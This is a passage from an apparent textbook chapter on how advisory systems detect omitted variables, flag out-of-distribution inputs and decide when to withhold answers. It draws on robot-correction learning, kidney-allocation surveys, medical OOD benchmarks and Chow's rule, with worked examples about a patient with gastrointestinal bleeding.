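The methods described so far need records of many cases and their outcomes. A method from robotics instead works from how a person corrects the machine.

The problem first appears in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018). A robot arm carries a cup, and a woman pushes it away because it is too close to her body. The robot's software has a variable for distance to the table but none for distance to people. Her push happens to bring the arm a little nearer the table. The usual learning method treats every correction as being about one of the software's variables, so the robot wrongly learns that she wants cups carried lower and carries them lower from then on.

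The fuller account is in Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. A hypothesis θ is a set of weights on the robot's variables, and it gives every possible action *u* a cost *C*_θ(*u*). The method assumes that people tend to choose low-cost actions but not perfectly, and it describes this with the Boltzmann model:

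P(*u* | θ, β) = exp(−β *C*_θ(*u*)) / Σ exp(−β *C*_θ(*u*′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions *u*′ that the person could have taken. The number β controls how closely the person's actions follow the costs. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, as if the person acted at random. At a very high β the person nearly always picks the cheapest action. Most earlier methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with θ, and they call it situational confidence. If β comes out low for every θ, none of the robot's hypotheses explains what the person did.

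A small invented case shows the calculation. A person can guide the cup along one of three paths, and the software has two hypotheses about what matters:

| Path | Cost if only the table matters | Cost if only the laptop matters |
|---|---|---|
| Low over the table | 0 | 1 |
| Wide of the laptop | 1 | 0 |
| Wide of the person's body | 1 | 1 |

Let β be either 0 or 2, and give all four combinations of hypothesis and β the same starting probability of 25%. At β = 0 each path has a probability of 1/3. At β = 2, a path with cost 0 has a probability of 1/(1 + 2*e*⁻²) = 0.787, and a path with cost 1 has a probability of 0.107. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the path that the person chose and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

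| Hypothesis and β | Start | After a path low over the table | After a path wide of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, β = 2 | 25% | 50% | 12% |
| Table, β = 0 | 25% | 21% | 38% |
| Laptop, β = 2 | 25% | 7% | 12% |
| Laptop, β = 0 | 25% | 21% | 38% |

The rule in the paper raises a flag when the most probable β is below a set threshold under every hypothesis. The first path raises no flag because the higher β is more probable under the table hypothesis. The path wide of the body raises one because β = 0 is more probable under both hypotheses. A second such path would raise the total probability of β = 0 from 76% to 91%. If the designers had fixed β at 2, the software would have assigned equal probability to table and laptop after any number of these paths, and could never have detected that neither was right.

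Physical corrections happen too fast for this full calculation, so the researchers instead compare the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's variables in the same way. In the 2018 version, the estimate of β is *k* / (2(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²)), where *u* is the actual push, *u*\* is the gentlest one, and *k* is the number of directions in which the person can push. If there are two directions and the robot's only variable is the cup's height, a push of 1 unit down and 0.2 sideways gives β = 25. A push of 1 unit down and 5 sideways gives only 0.04, since someone who only wanted the cup lower would be unlikely to push so hard to the side.

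In the user study, 12 people corrected a real robot arm on four household tasks. In two of the tasks, the software had no variable for what people were correcting. On those tasks, the new method ended significantly closer than the standard method to the path that the researchers had told people to teach. On the other two, it did no worse. Participants also reported less unwanted learning, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because the method reduces the effect of corrections that the software can't explain, but it can't work out what they were for.

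The software's confidence can also be low when no variable is missing. The cup's distance from the table was one of its variables, but when people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The formula's ideal was to lower it to table height immediately and keep it there, so a single good demonstration could look like a poor one.

Missed omissions are more worrying for an advisory system. In one test, people steered the cup away from their own bodies, and some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop. The software had a variable for the laptop but none for the person's body, so it assigned high confidence to the wrong explanation, that people were avoiding the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this error to become more common as the range of hypotheses grows, because one of them will fit almost any single correction fairly well, and the software will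 treat the remaining mismatch as slight noise in the person's behaviour. The only remedy they see is a lot more human input, because eventually no single hypothesis will fit all of it.

The same could happen in a hospital. Suppose the 34-year-old patient's doctor overrides the score and admits her because of the apixaban. A flexible program that learns from overrides could attribute the admission to her pulse of 104. That explanation fails only after doctors have sent home several other patients with the same pulse. The clearest evidence comes from pairs of patients with identical records, one admitted and the other discharged. Any weighting of the nine fields gives both patients the same chance *p* of admission, so the chance that a doctor admits the first and discharges the second is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4, theчance under random decisions. A run of such pairs therefore pushes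 β towards zero under every weighting. Inconsistent decisions by doctors would have the same effect, and ruling them out requires data on patient outcomes, as in ExpertTest.

### Moral omissions, which have no outcome to check against

A doctor's concern for a sole carer's child can change the decision *Ŷ* without being related to the outcome *Y*. The null hypothesis of ExpertTest then holds, and the test cannot distinguish the concern from tiredness. A manager could easily misread this result. Alur and colleagues (2023) say that if experts add no information, an organisation might consider limiting their power to override the algorithm. They also warn that the test covers only accuracy and that there may be other reasons to want a human decision.

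Agreement among experts can partly substitute for a measured outcome. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) studied a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Hotline workers decide which calls to investigate, and they want to know whether a child is at risk. The models built to support these decisions predict only whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home, but a family may badly need help even when removal is not in question.

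Each call had only one worker's decision, so the researchers had to infer whether other workers would agree. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and then estimated how much each worker's past decisions had influenced each prediction. When the model was confident and many workers had influenced its prediction, they assumed the workers would agree and trained the final model on the workers' judgment. For the other calls, they trained it on the recorded outcome. They found calls that workers treated as high-risk but a model of removals missed, and their method was significantly more precise on those calls.

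This corrects what the model predicts but adds no new input. If no field records that a patient has a child at home, a model trained on doctors' decisions can't learn how concern for the child affects them. Agreement among experts is also weak evidence that they are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or bias, and that the data alone cannot rule this out.

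The most direct way to find a moral omission is to ask people what should count. In research on who should receive a donated kidney, for example, one fact people raise is whether the patient has dependants. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 100 people online to name four facts about patients that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. They provided no list of options but gave age as an example.

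| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health linked to behaviour, such as drinking | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |

The researchers kept only the top three categories because three yes-or-no facts make just eight types of patient, and they presented the work as a proof of concept. The resulting model can't take a patient's children into account because that category wasn't among the three most popular, even though people who thought children should count outnumbered those who thought they shouldn't by more than three to one. Freedman and colleagues note that the counts reflect what came to mind in a short survey. More people might have supported a category if asked about it directly.

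A designer can use these numbers to estimate roughly how many people to ask. If 18% of people mention dependants without prompting, the chance that none of 10 interviewees does is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%. With 20 interviewees it is 2%. If only 1% of people would mention a fact, 20 interviews would miss it 82% of the time. So a modest round of open interviews should find the missing moral variables that people often mention, but will miss most of the ones they rarely mention.

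It also matters whom the designer asks. Freedman and colleagues remark that medical training does not seem especially helpful for judging how much a patient's dependants should matter. Gastroenterologists are well qualified to suggest apixaban as a missing field, but they have no special authority on how much the three-year-old should matter.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public and learned both which features they thought relevant and why. The interviewers asked open questions about what should and should not count before asking about further features from a prepared list. Twelve people thought a patient's dependants were relevant, mostly because a transplant would then help more people or keep children out of foster care. A few objected or were torn. Some thought counting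 dependants was unfair to people without children, and one pointed out that having dependants doesn't mean a patient will look after the kidney.

Those who agreed that dependants matter disagreed about how. Some cared only whether a patient had any, and others gave weight only to young children. Four of the 20 changed their minds about something during the interview. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some of these said more information about the patients might change them. A designer who collects only votes for or against a field would miss these disagreements, changes of mind and doubts.

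The reasons also help show whether a finding applies elsewhere. The complaint about unfairness is strong when two patients compete for one kidney, because favouring the parent denies the other patient a transplant. It is much weaker when a doctor is deciding whether one woman should stay the night, at least while the hospital has a free bed. The concern about what happens to the children applies in both cases.

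Surveys with a fixed list of features cannot find the variables that the list omits. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) described each kidney patient by age, drinking and number of young dependants, and asked people to choose between patients. That design can show how much weight people give to dependants, but it gives respondents no way to report that they care about something else.

Once a system is in use, override notes can replace interviews. When a doctor departs from the score's advice, the software can prompt for a one-line reason, and someone can regularly separate the reasons that an existing field covers from those that no field covers. A note such as "only carer of a toddler" is valuable even though no outcome will ever confirm it. (A later section covers whether overrides make decisions more accurate overall.) Optional notes will be patchy, however. The Georgia State advisors wrote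 comments on only about a third of their meetings.

Override notes also miss cases where the doctor never learns about the child, because the patient goes home as the score advises and there is no override to explain. Complaints and follow-up calls can reveal these cases, because the patient or her family knows what went wrong. If she collapsed that night and her child found her, a letter from her sister may be the hospital's only document connecting the discharge with the child. Receiving few complaints about a problem is weak evidence that it is rare, since people who are ill or busy with a small child may never write.

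Somebody then has to turn the letter into a field, and the obvious choice may not fit. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), another study that uses kidney patients, defines its feature as the number of children who depend on the patient. In the emergency department, that count would be 1 both for a mother whose sister is at home with the child and for a mother who has nobody to help. A better field would record whether anyone else can look after the child tonight.

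## Flagging unusual inputs with out-of-distribution detection

Override notes and interviews take months to collect, but an out-of-distribution detector can check each new record as it arrives because it needs only the inputs of past cases. It scores how much each case differs from the training cases and, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) sets out, flags the case if the score reaches a threshold. Two patients with identical records get the same score, so a feature missing from the records can trigger a flag only if it makes the recorded values unusual.

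### Range checks and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest detector is a range check, which flags any value outside the middle 99% of past patients' values. It would flag the pulse of 38 and the systolic pressure of 240 mentioned earlier, and staff can easily see why. But false alarms become more common as fields are added. If the score's four numerical fields were independent, the check would flag 3.9% of ordinary patients (1 − 0.99⁴), and with 100 such fields it would flag 63%. A range check also misses unusual combinations of ordinary values.

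Mahalanobis distance deals with combinations. For a case *x*, past cases with average μ, and a matrix Σ that records how much the variables vary and how they vary together, the squared distance is

*d*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).

With two variables the formula is short. Measure each one in standard deviations from its average, call the results *z*₁ and *z*₂, and let *r* be their correlation. Then

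*d*² = (*z*₁² − 2*r z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *r*²).

Suppose systolic and diastolic blood pressure have a correlation of 0.8. One patient is two standard deviations above average on both, and another is two above on systolic and two below on diastolic.

- For (2, 2), *d*² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.4.
- For (2, −2), *d*² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40.

If the past values follow a bell curve, 99% of patients have a *d*² below 9.2, so the detector flags only the second patient. Her combination of values is rare because patients with high systolic pressure usually have high diastolic pressure too. Neither value would stand out alone, since about one patient in 20 is at least that far from average on a given measurement.

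A combination like this can sometimes reveal a feature that the score omits. The pulse normally rises when heavy bleeding lowers the blood pressure, but beta blockers, a common group of heart drugs, keep the pulse slow. The score has no field for beta blockers, but low blood pressure with a slow pulse could trigger a flag. A doctor could then find out about the drug.

### Neighbours, densities and classifier scores

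Mahalanobis distance treats past patients as a single oval cloud. If they really form two clusters, one of mild bleeds and one of severe ones, the empty space between the clusters gets the lowest score of all. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this by averaging the distance from the new case to the *k* most similar past cases:

*s*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ ‖*x* − *x*₍*j*₎‖,

where *x*₍*j*₎ is the *j*-th nearest. A variant called the local outlier factor compares how crowded the case's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are.

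Density models estimate the probability density *p*(*x*) of the training inputs and use −log *p*(*x*) as the score, so rarer inputs score higher. Autoencoders are neural networks that compress a record and rebuild it. Their reconstruction error can serve as a similar score because it is usually larger for records unlike the training data.

Other detectors compute their score from the model that makes the prediction. The best-known score is 1 minus the highest probability the model gives to any outcome. For example, a model that predicts a 3% chance of death gives survival 97%, so the score is 0.03, while a predicted 45% chance of death gives a score of 0.45. If the model is a neural network, designers can also measure Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance on its internal features, the numbers it calculates just before its answer.

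Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unusual case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Results on intensive care records

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, ran the main benchmark on tabular medical data. They used two American databases of intensive care patients, eICU (54,826 patients after filtering) and MIMIC-IV (18,180). They tested seven density-based detectors and 17 that build on a network trained to predict death in hospital.

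They created unusual cases in three ways. Some came from the other database. Others came from the same database but from a group left out of training, such as patients aged 70 or under. For the rest, the researchers took an ordinary record and multiplied one value by 10, 100 or 1,000. These are some of the AUROCs for detectors trained on MIMIC-IV:

| Detector | Other database | Different care unit | Different age group | One value × 10 | One value × 1,000 |
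|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Mahalanobis distance on a network's features | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Confidence of a simple network | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Confidence of a transformer | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Several detectors recognised patients from the other database almost perfectly, though differences in how hospitals record data may have helped. None was good at distinguishing patients by age. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the age groups' records may overlap too much. That would not explain why the detectors often missed altered values, even when the error was tenfold.

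The simple network's confidence was far worse than guessing at flagging records from the other database and records with the largest errors. Its confidence tended to grow as inputs moved further from the training data, so the most absurd records got the most confident predictions. The transformer, a different type of network, had the same problem but less severely.

Making a model's uncertainty grow with distance from past cases can help it flag unusual inputs. In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025) compared a network of this kind with an ensemble, using 17 measurements from 21,139 intensive care patients to predict hospital deaths. The two predicted deaths equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.85, but the distance-aware network was better at signalling uncertainty when the researchers put random numbers into a patient's record or swapped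 entries.

### Giving more weight to variables that affect the prediction

A check based on a patient's overall distance from the average can miss an important unusual value when the record is long. If a record has 100 independent, normally distributed measurements, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the patient's squared distance from the average is typically about 100, give or take 14. A measurement three standard deviations out adds 9 to that total instead of the usual 1, and the extra 8 falls within the ordinary variation. With only five measurements, the total is typically 5, give or take 3, so an extra 8 stands out.

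Lu and Ishwaran (2026), in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, therefore compare cases only on the variables that matter to the prediction. Their method, OutPro, works as follows:

1. Train a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict the outcome. Each path through a tree is a rule such as "haemoglobin under 10 and pulse over 100".
2. Remove one variable's condition from a rule and check whether the cases that now fit have different outcomes. If this happens consistently, the variable gets a high weight. If it rarely happens, the method drops the variable.
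3. For a new case, find the past cases that most often fit its rules when the conditions are relaxed in this way.
4. Average the weighted distance to those cases, for example Σ *w*ₛ |*x*ₛ − *z*ₛ|, where *w*ₛ is the weight of variable *s* and *z* is a past case.

The researchers tested OutPro on 61 public tables with 10 to 124 variables each. It ranked best when the artificial anomalies had unusual combinations of values or values beyond the observed range. When the anomalies had only too many extreme values within the normal range, older methods such as the local outlier factor did better. Removing the weights made OutPro worse on every type of anomaly. The tests favour OutPro, though, because the researchers altered only the variables that another program had ranked as most predictive. On five sets of gene-activity data, the results were more mixed.

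An OOD score measures how closely a case resembles others, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the treatment was good. Lu and Ishwaran also applied OutPro to 6,142 patients who had surgery for oesophageal cancer. Among patients with deep tumours that had spread to the lymph nodes, those who had more nodes removed looked less unusual compared with everyone else. They take this as support for removing about 30 nodes when a surgeon suspects a deep tumour. Their survival predictions also favour removing more nodes, but the OOD scores add little support, since a patient can resemble many others who were all treated badly.

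### Tumour types that the classifier has never seen

Laboratories identify tumour types from DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA whose pattern differs between types. A classifier trained on these patterns can assign only the types in its training data, so it mislabels a tumour of any other type, sometimes with high confidence.

Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, trained one network on 65 classes of sarcoma (tumours of bone and soft tissue) and another on 91 classes of brain tumour. Each network reduced a sample to a few hundred internal features. The researchers summarised each class by a single direction in that feature space and flagged samples that did not line up with any of them. The sarcoma detector recognised brain tumours with an AUROC of 0.976, and the brain tumour detector recognised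 sarcomas with 0.957. Plain nearest-neighbour distance was almost as good, at 0.974 and 0.951. (The paper gives both 0.61 and 0.91 for Mahalanobis distance on the same test, so it is a poor guide to that method.)

The two collections came from different models of laboratory chip, so the detector might have been responding to the chip rather than the tumour type. Two results suggest that the chip was not the main cause. Many brain-collection samples of tumour types found in both collections correctly got low scores. The researchers also tested 33 patient samples of types outside the training data. The 27 from the same model of chip as the sarcomas had a median score of 0.82, against 0.31 for the sarcomas used in training. A classifier had given 14 of the 33 a confidence above 0.9, so a laboratory relying on confidence alone could have reported the wrong tumour.

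Even a detector this good produces many false alarms if unfamiliar tumours are rare. At the threshold that catches 95% of the brain tumours, it wrongly flags about 7% of sarcomas. If 10 samples in 1,000 were of unfamiliar types, it would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 69 samples of familiar types.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that no detector built on a supervised model is reliable. Such a model learns to tell the training classes apart, so neither its features nor its confidence shows whether a case comes from a different distribution. The features show whether the case is atypical in ways that matter for telling those classes apart, and the confidence shows how certain the model is about which class to choose.

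One simple failure case is a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. It never had to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so its features for dogs almost entirely overlap with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance on those features detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

A model can be uncertain about ordinary inputs and confident about foreign ones. Ordinary photographs that contain several objects made image classifiers uncertain, and confidence scores separated these photographs from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues tested 14 models at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, and the confidence-based scores also accepted, on average, more than 60% of foreign images. A medical risk model has the same weakness, since it may predict a 50% risk for a patient when its data include thousands of similar patients,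 or a 1% risk when they include none.

The usual remedies help less than their designers hope:

- **More data.** Uncertainty about the model itself shrinks as ordinary data accumulate, as described earlier for ensembles, and detection gets worse.
- **Larger models.** Even a very large image model had features that could not separate some foreign images from ordinary ones. A program trained on labelled examples of both still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC.
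- **An "anything else" class.** The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in that class but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

The last problem can also inflate test results. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes one reported improvement to fitting detectors on examples from the same foreign datasets later used to test them. Its remedy is to test each detector on a dataset it was not fitted on.

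Li and colleagues also object to density models, even though these do not depend on a classifier. A detector should estimate how likely a case is to come from elsewhere, which depends on what the foreign cases look like as well as on *p*(*x*). In their example, ordinary values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2. A perfect density model of the ordinary values gives high outlier scores to extremes on both sides, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 gives higher scores to higher values, and its AUROC is 0.92. Similarly, a perfect model of urea results would flag very low values as readily as very high ones, even if only the high ones were a concern.

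*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) discusses this argument and calls its own findings complementary. In 19 test settings, a program given labelled examples of both foreign and ordinary cases could separate them with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. Detectors fitted only on ordinary cases usually did worse, by 0.02 to 0.10 in most of the harder settings and by 0.29 in the hardest. The information needed to separate the cases was therefore often present, but a detector fitted only on ordinary cases had no examples showing which differences to look for.

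Balachandran also found that a test can make a detector look worse than it is. One detector scored 0.326 on a set of documents because memos, the supposedly unfamiliar class, had been in its training data. When the model was retrained without memos, the detector scored 0.911.

The tumour results show that supervised features can work well in practice. This largely fits Li and colleagues' argument, because they accept that training on many classes helps, and a network must learn a great deal about tumours to distinguish 65 sarcoma classes. A tool that predicts only whether a patient will need treatment is closer to the network that confused dogs with cats. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image network and found that a version's predictive accuracy did not reliably indicate how well it detected foreign images, so the most accurate model is not necessarily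 the best one to build on.

Lu and Ishwaran ask whether a case is unusual in ways that affect the prediction, and deliberately ignore other differences. This is arguably the more useful question for a doctor deciding whether to trust a risk score, though Li and colleagues would call it the wrong one. Both this question and the one Li and colleagues prefer concern only the recorded variables.

### Applying the detectors to the patient

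The 34-year-old woman's record is unremarkable. If past patients had an average pulse of 90 with a standard deviation of 18, her pulse of 104 is 0.8 standard deviations above average. If her urea, haemoglobin and blood pressure are each within one standard deviation of average, and the four measurements are uncorrelated, her squared Mahalanobis distance is at most 0.8² + 3 = 3.6, well below the 99% cutoff of 13.3 for four variables. A cutoff low enough to flag her could flag almost half of all patients.

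A nearest-neighbour detector would find many cases like hers, since nearly one patient in five in the six-hospital study described earlier scored 0 or 1. A density model would give her a low anomaly score for the same reason.

A detector could pick up apixaban only if the drug changed her recorded values. If it had made her bleed heavily, her haemoglobin might have fallen and her urea risen, but the score already gives points for both. A flag would add information only if the drug produced an unusual combination of values, as a beta blocker can. Warfarin, another blood thinner, usually shows up in a clotting test called the INR, but the score doesn't include that test.

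The child has no effect on any of the nine values, so none of these detectors can react to her. If the hospital added a field for sole carers, OutPro would drop the field unless it improved the prediction. A detector that treats all fields equally would flag the patient only if sole carers were rare among past patients, which has nothing to do with how much the child should matter.

### What the detectors are good for

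Out-of-distribution detection is most clearly useful for catching coding errors. British laboratories report haemoglobin in grams per litre, while the points table given earlier uses grams per decilitre. If somebody enters a male patient's result of 90 without converting it, the patient gets 0 points instead of 6. No living person has a haemoglobin of 90 g/dL, so a range check catches the error.

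Unit errors in urea are harder to detect. A result of 12 mmol/L is equivalent to about 34 mg/dL of urea nitrogen and earns 4 points. If someone enters it without converting it, it becomes 12 mg/dL, which is normal and earns none. A detector that checks one patient at a time would probably miss this, but if a new analyser reported every result in the wrong unit, the department's average would drop sharply.

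Averaging detector scores across a group of patients can also reveal a change in the patient population. The best detector of a different age group in MIMIC-IV had an AUROC of 0.57, which is nearly useless for one patient. If the scores follow bell curves, the two groups' averages differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The average of 400 patients' scores has a standard error of a twentieth of a standard deviation, so a complete change from one age group to the other would show up clearly.

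When a hospital starts using a tool developed elsewhere, the detector may flag patients just because they come from a new place. In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested 17 detectors for this problem on 14 data tables, some of them medical. They wanted detectors to accept familiar kinds of case from a new source, such as a new person or a later period, and to flag kinds of case missing from the reference data. On one table of gesture recordings, the model's median confidence was 0.98 for familiar gestures from familiar sources, 0.51 for familiar gestures from new sources, and 0.76 for a gesture new to the model. A detector that flags low confidence would therefore have flagged familiar gestures from new sources ahead of the new gesture.

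Common test methods hide this problem by putting records from the same sources in both the reference data and the test. On six of the tables, this mixing raised the AUROCs of eight detectors by 5 to 16 percentage points. Wu and colleagues instead divide the sources into at most five sets, remove one set at a time from the reference data and score its records against the rest. Their detector uses these scores as a baseline for how high harmless records from a new source tend to score. It reached an average AUROC of 0.82, against 0.74 for a nearest-neighbour detector. A hospital group could do something similar by leaving out one hospital at a time.

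Li and colleagues point out that when inputs change only mildly, as with images from another hospital, users may prefer a model that still works to one that only flags the difference. If the bleeding score predicts just as well at the new hospital, flagging each patient there would waste the doctors' time.

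## Setting the point at which the system withholds an answer

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, so it can withhold an answer even on an ordinary record. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. A higher threshold usually prevents more errors but leaves more cases for staff, so designers need a way to choose the threshold.

### Chow's rule

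C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and withholding costs *d*. If the system's answer has a probability *q* of being right, answering costs 1 − *q* on average. Answering is therefore at least as good as withholding when 1 − *q* ≤ *d*, which means

*q* ≥ 1 − *d*.

If *d* is 0.1, a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a withheld one, and the system should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. With two possible outcomes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the system never needs to withhold if *d* is 0.5 or more. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) derives the same rule from a table of penalties, and notes that the option to withhold lowers the overall expected penalty because the system uses it only when answering has a higher expected penalty.

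Chow's rule assumes that the confidence figures are correct. If a model is right only 85% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, it will give answers that it should withhold at *d* = 0.1. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) therefore advises against applying the rule directly to estimated confidence. Designers can instead choose the threshold based on the model's performance on past cases.

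Errors also rarely do equal harm. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general rule of finding the answer with the lowest expected loss and withholding it if that loss is higher than the loss from withholding. For the bleeding patients, suppose that wrongly sending someone home counts as a loss of 19 and an unnecessary admission as a loss of 1. If the risk of needing treatment is *p*, the expected loss is 19*p* for discharge and 1 − *p* for admission. Without a third option, the hospital should admit patients above a risk of 5%, the threshold in the earlier example of 1,000 patients. Suppose the tool can also refer a patient to a senior doctor, at a loss of 0.76.

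| Risk | Cost of discharge | Cost of admission | Cost of referral | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.54% | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.76 | Discharge |
| 10% | 1.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | Referral |
| 50% | 9.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 | Admission |

The tool should discharge patients with a risk of up to 4%, admit those at 24% or more, and refer everyone in between. It admits the patient at 50% without a referral because admission is clearly the safer choice, even though her outcome is about as uncertain as it can be.

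### Risk-coverage curves

It is often hard to assign a penalty to a referral. A hospital may find it easier to say that no more than 2% of the tool's answers should be wrong, or that its doctors can review 20% of patients. Franc and colleagues prove that a target error rate, a target coverage and a known penalty for withholding all lead to the same kind of rule, a cutoff on expected loss. To hit a target exactly, the system may have to choose at random among cases at the cutoff. That could be awkward for a points table, which gives large groups of patients the same score.

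A risk-coverage curve shows which combinations of error rate and coverage a model can reach. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, produced these results with a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories:

| Target error rate | Share of images answered | Errors among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
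| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% |
| None | 100% | about 6.5% |

The network avoided most of its errors by withholding about a fifth of its answers. A perfect ranking, which would put every right answer ahead of every wrong one, would have done much better. It would let a model that is right 93.5% of the time answer 93.5% of cases without a mistake.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the shortfall to five sources: outcomes that the inputs don't fully determine, a model too simple for the task, confidence scores that rank cases in the wrong order, small samples, and a catch-all category that includes changes in the data after training. They also show why rescaling confidence to match observed accuracy, which designers often do, does little to reduce the shortfall. Rescaling might, for example, turn every 99% into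 93%. If it keeps the cases in the same order, a hospital that refers the least confident 20% will refer the same patients as before. Rescaling is still worthwhile for a hospital that uses Chow's rule with a fixed *d*, because that rule depends on the confidence value itself. To improve the curve, designers need a better ranking, which might come from combining several models or from a confidence score that uses more of the model's internal features.

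### Guaranteeing an error rate

Designers can easily set a threshold for a target coverage, the share of cases the system answers. As *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes, they run the model on cases not used in training and take a percentile of the confidence scores as the threshold. To answer 80% of cases, they use the 20th percentile.

An error rate takes more care, because a threshold can look good on the held-out cases by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the following procedure:

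1. Sort the held-out cases by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the cases above it.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors.
4. If that rate is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more cases. If not, raise it. Then repeat.

Suppose the tool answers 300 held-out cases without an error. If its true error rate were 1%, the probability of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the hospital can be 95% sure that the true rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so the procedure applies a stricter standard at each attempt. For the photographs, the researchers used about 5,000 held-out images and required 99.9% certainty.

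Conformal prediction, a family of methods dating from the late 1990s, works with almost any model. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide when to withhold an answer. For each of two possible outcomes, the program measures how strange a new patient would look with that outcome, for example by the distance to the nearest past patient who had it. It keeps an outcome only if more than a chosen share ε of cases look at least as strange. The program answers if exactly one outcome remains and withholds if both or neither do.

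In the basic version, the true outcome is missing from the remaining set in a share ε of cases. The error rate among the answers is different, and the researchers found that earlier papers had used incorrect or conflicting formulas for it. Suppose that ε is 5% and that, among 1,000 patients, the program keeps one of two possible outcomes for 600, both for 390 and neither for 10. It should miss the true outcome about 50 times. The 10 empty sets all miss it and the 390 double sets always include it, so about 40 of the misses fall among the 600 answers, an error rate of 6.7% rather than 5%. The method can also leave many cases unanswered. On one dataset, a simple version never narrowed the set to a single outcome for more than about 40% of cases.

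These guarantees rest on exchangeability, the assumption that every order in which the cases could have arrived is equally probable. The new patient must be statistically no different from the patients used to set the threshold. If blood thinner use rose from 3% to 10% in the earlier invented example, the average risk would reach 3.8%, breaking a promise that at most 3% of such discharges would be wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem with Google's mammography system in England's National Health Service. After a study of 115,973 past mammograms, the researchers ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough that they had to reset the threshold.

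Withholding answers can break exchangeability. A guarantee for all patients doesn't automatically hold for the ones whose cases the tool answers, because they are no longer a typical sample. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) fixes this with a selection rule that treats old and new cases alike, whatever order they come in.

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, extend the guarantees to errors of different sizes, such as a forecast of a hospital stay that is wrong by one day or by ten. They distinguish two limits that a buyer could easily confuse. A 1% limit on total risk allows about 10 errors per 1,000 patients, even if the tool answers for only 100 of them, so a tenth of its answers could be wrong. A 1% limit on the risk per answer allows only about one error in those 100.

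Their method can also adjust for covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If a hospital starts to see older patients and its tool records age, the change might be a covariate shift. Growing use of a drug that the tool doesn't record is not a covariate shift, because it changes the outcomes of patients whose inputs look the same.

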